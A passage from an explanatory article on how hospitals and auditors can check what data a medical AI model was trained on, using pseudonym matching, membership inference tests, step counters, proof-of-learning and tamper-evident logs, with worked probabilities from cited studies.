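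If 1,000 people opted out at Hospital A, the hospital can compute the pseudonyms of all 1,000, including those for retired patient numbers, and have a program compare them with the manifest. Sampling is the wrong method here because it can easily miss a few forbidden records, and each one breaks the promise made to a patient who opted out. The hospital should run the comparison itself, using only the manifest's column of pseudonyms, so that the developer doesn't receive a list of people who objected.

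A search may find nobody because it is broken, so the auditor should include some patients whose records should be in the training data, say 50 from the hospital's export log whom the developer hasn't reported removing. If the program finds all 50 and none of the 1,000, the result is evidence that the 1,000 are absent. If it finds only 41 of the 50, the pseudonyms don't match properly, and the auditor can't yet conclude anything from the failure to find the 1,000.

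### What an outsider can test without the logs

Hospital D should test the detector on its own patients, whatever the documentation shows. But if some of those patients were in the training set, perhaps because they once attended one of the three supplying hospitals, the test may overstate the detector's accuracy. Knolle and colleagues' study of memorisation bias found that sensitivity and specificity both rose significantly for returning patients whose health hadn't changed. Hospital D should therefore ask the developer and its suppliers to help exclude training-set patients from the test.

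Membership inference needs no logs either. It relies on the fact that models tend to be slightly more confident about cases they trained on. The strongest methods compare the model's confidence in a record with that of reference models, some trained on the record and some not. For one record, the probability that a model trained on it gives a higher score than a model that wasn't is

Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

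where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the scores in each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that models trained on the woman's front view are 88% confident of the right answer and the others 82%. On the log-odds scale that the method uses, these are 2.0 and 1.5. If both spreads are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for every patient in seven medical datasets, using 200 models for each. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. Larger models exposed more people. In one skin image dataset, no patients scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, while one in ten did with a much larger, more accurate one.

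The exposed patients often came from small groups. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common than in the whole dataset, Black patients 31% more common and cancer patients 18% more common. Among mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the exposed 1%, although the models had learned only to grade breast density. Askari and Golnari report that unusual findings predicted exposure in chest X-ray models, but how strongly a model encoded a patient's sex, race or age hardly did. The two results are compatible if rarity exposes people.

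These figures come from researchers who trained the models themselves and knew which records they had used. Hospital D has one finished model. Knolle and colleagues ran the closest test to its situation, attacking two openly available chest X-ray models with a single ready-made reference model and no graphics processor. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65. The training and comparison images came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals rather than whether an image was used in training.

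Such tests detect the wider effect of memorisation, in which a model's answer to a record depends on whether it trained on that record. Models that generate text or images can also reproduce a training record. An auditor can test a generator of health records by prompting it with part of a patient's history, as in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. The auditor must already know that part of the history, which limits a thief but not a hospital that holds the full history.

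### Why a weak result settles nothing

For the most exposed chest X-ray model in Askari and Golnari's study, the test flagged 12.4% of training images at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of images outside the training set. If there is an even chance that the developer trained on a patient's X-ray, a positive result raises that chance to 99%. A negative result is almost no evidence that the X-ray wasn't used, lowering the chance only to 47%, because the test misses about seven out of eight training images.

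A flag can also mislead. If only one in 100 patients like her was in the training set, a flag raises the chance that she was in it from 1% to just 56%. For the least exposed of the study's main set-ups, where the test flagged 0.47% of training images, a flag raises that chance to about 5%.

The training method can also hide whether a patient's records were used. Under patient-level differential privacy, the developer adds noise during training so that no single patient can change the model much. Knolle and colleagues trained models this way on electrocardiograms from a collection of 1.8 million patients, and the models showed no significant memorisation of any record they were trained on. The protection reduced diagnostic accuracy somewhat.

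Membership inference tests can mistake an easy image for a training record, because a model may answer confidently on an image it never saw. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a correction for this in image generators. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, 2025) reports large disparities between the records picked out by different attacks, and by repeated runs of the same attack. An auditor who runs one test once and finds nothing may have chosen the wrong test. A result near chance also doesn't rule out a better attack later, as *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* acknowledges about its own result.

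Testing whether a model was trained on a group of records is easier than testing for a single record. Suppose Hospital A suspects that the developer trained on 1,000 X-rays it never agreed to share. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test should flag about one X-ray if the developer used none of them, 13 if it used 100 and 124 if it used all of them. The hospital can set the threshold with X-rays taken after the model's release, which can't have been in the training set, as long as they come from the same scanners. Choosing X-rays with rare findings would make their use easier to detect. If the test caught only 0.47% of training images, it would flag about five of the 1,000 even if the developer had used them all, so the hospital would need more images.

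A clear result for the group would justify demanding the developer's records, but it wouldn't show who trained on the images, because the developer may have started from someone else's model.

### Proving that a model came from a stated dataset

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, aims to provide stronger evidence than a log. The developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data, and a checker repeats some stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. The detector trains for 30 epochs in six hours, so repeating three epochs takes 36 minutes, but this has only a 10% chance of catching a false entry confined to one epoch. Repeating all 30 takes six hours and requires all the X-rays.

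Even a full repeat of the training could well miss a change to single records, such as a swap of two images among 120,000. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to accept small differences between the repeated and the original parameters, and the effect of the swap may be no larger than these. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such proofs.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it trained on files with certain hashes without showing the files to anyone, but the proofs take a long time to generate. A system published in 2024 needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, the detector's 225,000 steps would take more than six years. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, so the method will become attractive if proving gets thousands of times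 faster.

Even a flawless proof that a model was trained on a particular file, such as the Kaggle stroke table, does not show whether the patients in that file exist. To find out, the auditor still has to take a list of pseudonyms to a hospital and check them against its records.

### Operators who leave entries out

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed the entries after the developer lodged the root of its Merkle tree, but not that the log is complete. If the developer trained on 5,000 extra X-rays and never logged them, every proof would still check out, and the 59 sampled patients would all be genuine. The proofs would also check out if the logging program had crashed for two epochs and left a gap by accident.

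An auditor can find omissions from the training records only by comparing them with records kept separately, and the hospitals' export logs are the best source. If the hospitals sent 123,140 images, the 120,000 in the manifest and those on the list of removals should add up to that number, and any image missing from both needs an explanation. The auditor can also draw a random sample from the export logs and check whether each image appears in the manifest or on the list of removals.

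An auditor can also compare the manifest with the step counter that many programs save in each checkpoint. With 64 images in a batch, 120,000 images take 1,875 steps per epoch, or 56,250 steps over 30 epochs. If the final checkpoint's counter is at 58,620, the run used about 5,000 more images per epoch than the manifest lists, or someone restarted it. The cloud provider's bill for processor time gives a rougher check, but the developer can't edit it.

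A dishonest developer can train a second model on hidden data and sell it with the clean log from the first. The auditor can catch this by comparing the hash of the file installed at Hospital D with the hash in the log. If the developer has forged the log to end in the second model's hash, only repeating the training would expose the forgery, and only if the hidden data changed the model by more than the checker's tolerance. A group membership test might also raise suspicion, but someone would have to guess whose X-rays were in the hidden set.
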